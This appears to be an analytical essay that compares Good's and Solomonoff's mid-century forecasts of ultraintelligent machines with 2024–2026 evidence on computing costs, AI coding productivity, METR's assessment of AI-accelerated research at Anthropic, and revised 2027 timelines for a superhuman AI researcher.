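All the dates Good gave for an ultraintelligent machine have passed without one. Solomonoff's equations were meant to apply from about 2025, so their predictions are only now becoming testable.

### Good's moving date

Good made four forecasts over eleven years. Muehlhauser (2016), who studied early predictions about AI for the funding organisation Open Philanthropy, collected them from the original texts.

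| Year | What Good expected | When |
|---|---|---|
| 1959 | A "really useful artificial brain" | In 20 years, multiplied or divided by 1½, so between 1972 and 1989 |
| 1962 | A machine that starts an explosion in science | 1978 |
| 1965 | An ultraintelligent machine | More probably than not by 2000 |
| 1970 | An ultraintelligent machine | About 1994, give or take ten years |

Good's 1959 guess was conditional on somebody building the brain within a century, which he thought likely. Between 1962 and 1970, his predicted date moved 16 years later, or two years for every year that passed.

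The 1965 forecast was the most cautious. Good said only that it was "more probable than not", so its failure doesn't count much against him. The 1970 forecast is harder to excuse. If Good, a statistician, meant the ten years as a standard deviation, that forecast is already off by more than three standard deviations.

He was more optimistic than most of his colleagues. Muehlhauser also reports a 1972 survey of 67 British and American computer scientists. Only 27% expected machines with adult human intelligence within 20 years, and 42% thought they would take more than 50.

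Good's cost estimates have held up better than his dates. In 1959 he estimated that a machine capable of starting an intelligence explosion would cost $100 million. In 1962 he raised this to 10^8.7 dollars, or about $500 million, give or take a factor of ten. Adjusted for inflation, that range is very roughly $500 million to $50 billion today. OpenAI spent something like $5 billion on computing for research and development in 2024, so Good was at least right about the scale of a serious attempt.

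### Networks, rewards and language

Good was right about several features of later machines. In 1962 he thought that builders might have to train a brain-like network with rewards, first by demonstration and later in conversation. This is quite close to how developers today train large neural networks, first on examples of human writing and then with rewards for good answers.

He also asked whether people would ever program a computer in "ordinary typed language". He thought they could if and only if machines could translate almost perfectly, because both tasks require a grasp of meaning. Both abilities arrived together, in the same language models. He had expected translation to require a deep analysis of meaning, but the models learned it from text without anyone completing such an analysis.

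Two of Good's endnotes seem to have held up even better. In one, he says people would tend to credit a machine with judgement when its designers didn't fully understand the logic of its decision, and that training by reward was likely to produce such decisions. In the other, he passes on a warning from a correspondent, R. A. Fairthorne, that experiments on artificial neural networks could be very misleading if the networks were too small, as they were for decades.

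Good was wrong about some of the engineering. In 1965 he suggested giving many of the machine's elements tiny short-range radio transmitters and receivers, so that the elements could all work in parallel. Chips use wires instead, and most artificial neurons today are only numbers that a processor multiplies together.

Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, judged the timing better. Muehlhauser quotes a 1963 article in which Shannon called neural networks an important line of research but expected nothing spectacular from them for a decade or two. Networks then had at most a few thousand simulated neurons, and Shannon estimated that a brain has ten billion. Good saw the same gap but thought that money and fast components would close it within about 16 years.

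### The price of a brain

Solomonoff's start date of 2025 depends on his 1985 estimate that a brain's worth of hardware cost $10 million, and on that price halving every four years.

Prices fell much faster than that. Muehlhauser mentions that a Samsung Galaxy S6 phone from 2015 is 2.9 million times as fast as an IBM 704 computer from 1954. Speed alone therefore doubled about every 2.8 years. The phone also cost thousands of times less, so the price of a calculation halved slightly more often than every two years.

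The price of computing fell even faster when measured from 1985, the year of Solomonoff's paper. The Cray-2, a supercomputer released that year, cost around $15 million and could do about 1.9 billion calculations a second. Nvidia's H100, an AI chip from 2022, costs around $30,000 and does about 34 trillion of the same kind. The price of a given computing speed therefore halved 23 times in 37 years, or once every 19 months. At the lower precision that AI needs, the H100 does about a quadrillion (10^15) calculations a second, which shortens the halving time to 16 months. Solomonoff's later figure of 18 months was about right.

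If Solomonoff's 1985 price had also been right, hardware with a brain's computing power would now cost about ten cents. Nobody knows how much computing a brain does, but a common middle guess is 10^15 calculations a second. On that guess, one H100, which costs about $30,000, matches a brain. Solomonoff had forecast $10,000, or $30,000 to $100,000 with the correction in his afterthoughts.

Solomonoff was nearly right about 2025 only because two large errors cancelled out. Performing 10^15 calculations a second in 1985 would have taken half a million Cray-2s, costing about $8 trillion. His figure of $10 million was too low by a factor of almost a million, and he underestimated the next forty years of progress by about the same factor.

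This agreement depends heavily on the middle estimate of the brain's computing power. Other estimates run from a hundred times lower to a hundred times higher, which would put the price between $300 and $3 million.

### Ten million dollars a year

Solomonoff's estimate of spending was much further off. He assumed a constant $10 million a year, and OpenAI's research computing in 2024 cost about 500 times as much. Spending hasn't been constant either. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd (2026) calculates that the combined revenue of leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2 times in 2024 and 4.7 times in 2025, and points out that more revenue means more money for computing.

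At $30,000 a chip, the real spending of $5 billion a year buys about 170,000 brain-sized chips, nearly 17 times the ten thousand computer scientists Solomonoff had in mind. With R at 17 and everything else in his equations unchanged, the community becomes infinite after about 15 months. Starting the equations at the beginning of 2025 puts the infinity point in spring 2026.

The infinity point didn't come, most likely because hardware with the computing power of a brain can't yet do a scientist's work, although Solomonoff's equations assume it can. Companies also use much of their research computing to train models and run experiments rather than to run machine researchers. Solomonoff's price calculation estimated only when the hardware would become affordable, and that estimate was good. He used separate milestones for the development of the intelligence itself.

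### The milestones in late 2026

The dates below come from adding up Solomonoff's estimates for each step, starting from the range he considered much more likely for milestone B and counting his "few years" between D and E as three.

| Milestone | His dates | State in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| B: general theory of problem solving | 1987–2010 | No agreed theory, though there are general methods of training |
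| C: useful work on self-improvement | 1992–2020 | Reached, though people still choose most of the goals |
| D: reading almost any English text | 1992–2020 | Reached |
| E: human-level problem solving in its fields | 1995–2023 | Reached for well-specified work, less clearly for deciding what to work on |
| F: capacity of the computer science community | 2005–2033 | Not reached |
| G: many times that capacity | 2016–2044 | Not reached |

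Solomonoff's full range of 1 to 50 years for B puts G between 2015 and 2069. A forecast that wide is hard to get wrong, but he also predicted the order of the milestones, which is easier to test, and B has not followed that order.

Solomonoff allowed that something "superficially like" milestone E might be possible without a general theory. He was thinking of Japan's Fifth Generation project, which aimed to put many expert systems into one very large, fast computer. He correctly expected that expert systems would not reach milestone E, but large trained networks have since made considerable progress toward it without the theory he was waiting for.

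Solomonoff's advice on milestone D was half right. Machines did have to learn English, but developers mostly trained them on enormous quantities of ordinary text instead of starting with simple sentences. He also wanted a machine to add what it read to its store of knowledge, but a typical language model still doesn't permanently learn from a document it reads after training.

The best public evidence on milestone C comes from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. *When AI builds itself* reports the company's test in which Claude has to make the code that trains a small AI model run faster without breaking it. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make the code four times as fast. Claude Opus 4 averaged about three times the original speed in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview averaged about 52 times in April 2026.

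Another, less narrow experiment tested whether a weak model can train a stronger one without holding it back. The researchers measured the gap between the weak model's performance and the strong model's performance when trained on correct answers. Two people closed about 23% of the gap in a week. A group of Claude agents, designing their own experiments, closed 97% after 800 hours of combined work and about $18,000 of computing. But people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rule, and the agents' method didn't transfer cleanly to full-sized models.

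Eurisko never managed to improve its own central code, but as of May 2026, Claude had written more than 80% of the code Anthropic was adding to its systems. That seems to satisfy Solomonoff's wording, which requires only that a machine "usefully work on" improving itself.

Milestone E is harder to judge, because human researchers do more than carry out experiments. In March 2024, Claude Opus 3 could complete software tasks that take a person about four minutes. Two years later, Claude Opus 4.6 could complete tasks that take a person about 12 hours, but Anthropic reported large gaps in Claude's judgement about which goals to pursue.

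To measure that judgement, the company found 129 moments when a researcher working with Claude had taken an unhelpful direction, and asked various models what they would have done next. Mythos Preview's suggestion beat the person's 64% of the time, compared with 51% for the best model five months earlier. The improvement over time is more informative than the score, because the test favours the models. It includes only moments when the person had room to do better, and another copy of Claude was the judge.

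Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) conclude in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, an update from METR, that the abilities that matter for AI research are improving quickly and getting harder to measure.

Solomonoff allowed about ten years between milestones E and F, mostly for building ten thousand copies of the first machine. Copying should now take much less time, because AI companies already own far more than ten thousand suitable chips. If one of them builds a machine as good as a human researcher, it could start thousands of copies almost at once.

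### Does AI make programmers faster?

Randomised trials are the most reliable way to measure how much AI speeds up work. In the best-known one, in early 2025, METR asked experienced open-source programmers to list tasks on their own projects, then randomly chose which ones they could use AI for. Contrary to expectations, the programmers took about 20% longer with AI, though they believed it had made them about 20% faster.

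That result is now out of date. METR (2026) reports newer data in which AI speeds programmers up, by an estimated 4% to 20%. METR thinks these estimates are too low because many programmers no longer want to give up AI for half their tasks, so those who gain most from it are the least likely to take part. This problem grows as AI gets more useful, which makes such trials less reliable.

Surveys avoid this difficulty but rely on people's ability to judge their own speed. In March 2026 Anthropic asked 130 of its research staff to compare their output with Mythos Preview to what it would be without any AI. The median answer was about four times as much, though Anthropic thought the true figure was somewhat lower. METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic risk report that relied on a staff survey and concluded that the survey was weak evidence, because of its small sample, its framing of the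 questions, and the earlier finding that people judge their own speed badly.

Counting the code engineers write is a way to measure productivity without relying on self-reports. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical Anthropic engineer added eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic calls this "almost certainly an overstatement" of the gain in productivity, since more code isn't necessarily better.

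Even eight times as much good code would produce less than eight times as much research. Suppose half the time on a project goes to coding and the other half to reading, thinking and discussion. If coding becomes eight times as fast and nothing else changes, the project finishes 1.8 times as fast, and it would finish only twice as fast even if coding took no time.

METR's Thomas Kwa (2026) tried to work out what the eightfold figure implies if researchers can partly replace other work with code, for instance by trying an idea instead of arguing about it. In the simplest version, coding and other work count equally, and output is the square root of their product. Eight times as much code with the same amount of other work then gives √8, or about 2.8, times as much research. The answer hardly changes if the two kinds of work are easier or harder to substitute for each other.

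It changes more if the code isn't comparable. If AI uses 1.8 times as many lines to do the same thing, eight times as many lines do only 4.4 times as much, and the gain in research is 2.1 times. Programmers also use AI to write things they would never have written by hand, and many of these contribute little. Kwa still thinks the gain was probably above two, though some colleagues at METR object to concluding so much from a single measure.

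### From faster researchers to faster progress

The figures so far concern people's output. But progress also depends on computers for experiments and training, and AI assistants don't directly supply more of those.

METR found that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that a small team spent 11 weeks between August and October 2026 studying Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. The main measure was an internal version of Epoch AI's capabilities index, which combines many tests into one score.

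The estimated speed-up ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times, depending on how one analyses the tests, and falls to 1.4 times when models from other companies are included. The team was confident that faster growth in training computing didn't explain the rise. It tentatively guessed that AI assistance accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration, and that other causes had mattered more in late 2025.

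Outsiders can't check the 80% figure, because Anthropic redacted the reasons for it. METR also says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

The pace of progress has nearly doubled before for another reason. Epoch AI found that the best score on its index began to rise 90% faster in April 2024. This coincided with the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer, and with much heavier use of reinforcement learning. Epoch AI saw a similar change in three of the four measures it examined, but none in the fourth. Few people would attribute that acceleration to AI doing research. A better training method can raise the pace for a year or two without any feedback loop.

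If METR is right about the cause, however, AI must be speeding up the researchers by much more than two. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains why. (Cotra works at METR but didn't take part in the assessment.) The argument runs backwards from progress to labour:

1. Capability grows through better algorithms and through more training computing. If each contributes half and the growth of computing stays the same, doubling the total means that algorithms must improve three times as fast. Cotra uses two to three times, to allow for uncertainty about the size and cause of the speed-up.
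2. Better algorithms require both researchers and experiments. If the two matter equally and the computing for experiments stays the same, the gain in labour has to be the square of the gain in algorithms, or four to nine times.
3. Faster progress also uses up the easy ideas sooner. After several months of it, the researchers need a further boost just to keep up the new pace. This brings the figure to roughly ten.

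Ten times here means each researcher works as if a day lasted ten days, which is more valuable than having ten times as many people. Anthropic's staff informally report a gain of about 12 times from the company's internal models. Cotra finds the two figures surprisingly close. This isn't strong confirmation, though, because the first depends on a chain of assumptions and the second on self-reports, the evidence METR trusts least.

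The argument also shows that faster coding may achieve little. If we start from Kwa's figure of 2.8 and work forwards through the same steps, algorithms improve 1.7 times as fast, but total progress is only about a third faster.

Anthropic's safety policy sets a warning threshold at a doubling of the pace of progress that is plausibly due to AI. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR considers it plausible that the company's models had already crossed the early warning threshold by 15 July, but agrees that the risk of catastrophe from them was low. Mowshowitz notes that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had forecast a smaller speed-up for the year, of only 1.15 to 1.3 times.

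### A new set of dates

METR's figures implied a 1.7-fold acceleration from AI alone by November 2026. The AI Futures Project, a group that publishes scenarios and forecasts about advanced AI, had a model in which this had less than a 4% chance. The group therefore revised its forecast dates in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), five days after METR published its assessment.

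They forecast the arrival of a "superhuman AI researcher". They define this as the point where a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human researchers in the world without AI. They used six methods:

| Method | Date |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent improvement in AI's research judgement | July or September 2027 |
| Extend staff's own estimates of how much AI speeds them up | Mid-2028 |
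| Extend Anthropic's figures on how far AI has automated its research tasks | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growing speed-up that each extra point on the capabilities index brings | July or December 2027 |
| A simple model by Tom Davidson, which assumes that software alone can sustain an explosion | During 2027 |
| The group's own model, keeping only the runs that match METR's estimate | February 2027 |

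All the members now think that such a researcher will probably arrive in 2027 unless people deliberately slow development. They also give a 35–65% chance that, before 2028, AI will surpass top experts at virtually every task, which is close to Good's definition of an ultraintelligent machine.

The methods share inputs, which makes their agreement less impressive. Most use data from a single company, and several use the same staff estimates or METR's assessment, so an error in either would move several dates at once. The old model gave one result a less than 4% chance. The group concludes that the model was wrong, but the measurement could instead have been too high, and METR's own range goes down to 1.3 times. The group published quickly and says its modelling may contain mistakes, though it doubts that they would change the main conclusions.

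Good's record is a reason for caution about dates, but his forecasts are only partly comparable to the 2027 forecasts. He based his on the number of neurons in a brain and the speed of electronic components, and he had no machine that could do research. The 2027 forecasts extend trends in machines that already do some research. Good also kept postponing his date, whereas the 2027 date has moved closer.

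### Has c risen above 1?

In Solomonoff's model, the pace of progress is proportional to c, the capacity of the research community, so c reaches 2 once machines have doubled the pace. Writing more code therefore doesn't count toward that doubling, and neither does progress from hiring more people or buying more training chips.

METR's assessment is the closest thing yet to a measurement of c. If AI has made Anthropic's algorithms improve two to three times as fast, then c is between 2 and 3 for that company's software. If c is measured by the researchers' labour instead, it would be about 10. Solomonoff's equations, in which λ is 1, don't distinguish these two measures. If λ is ½, ten times the labour gives about three times the pace, so the two measures are consistent.

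But his c covers the whole research community. If a company that does a tenth of the world's AI research doubles its pace and nobody else speeds up, c is only 1.1. The other leading companies use similar tools, so the true figure is probably higher, but no one has examined those companies as closely as METR examined Anthropic.

Solomonoff's x is the amount of computing that a dollar buys, but METR's evidence is about software. For hardware, c would be 2 if the price of computing started to halve every nine months instead of every 18, without a matching rise in the number of human chip designers. The price comparisons above show no sign of this, but they end in 2022, before AI could have done much of the design work.

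Solomonoff's main schedule, with the equations starting in 2025 and R at 0.1, predicts that c will be about 1.2 at the end of 2026 and reach 2 in about 2030. If the community-wide figure were close to METR's estimate for Anthropic, progress would be several years ahead of this 1985 forecast.
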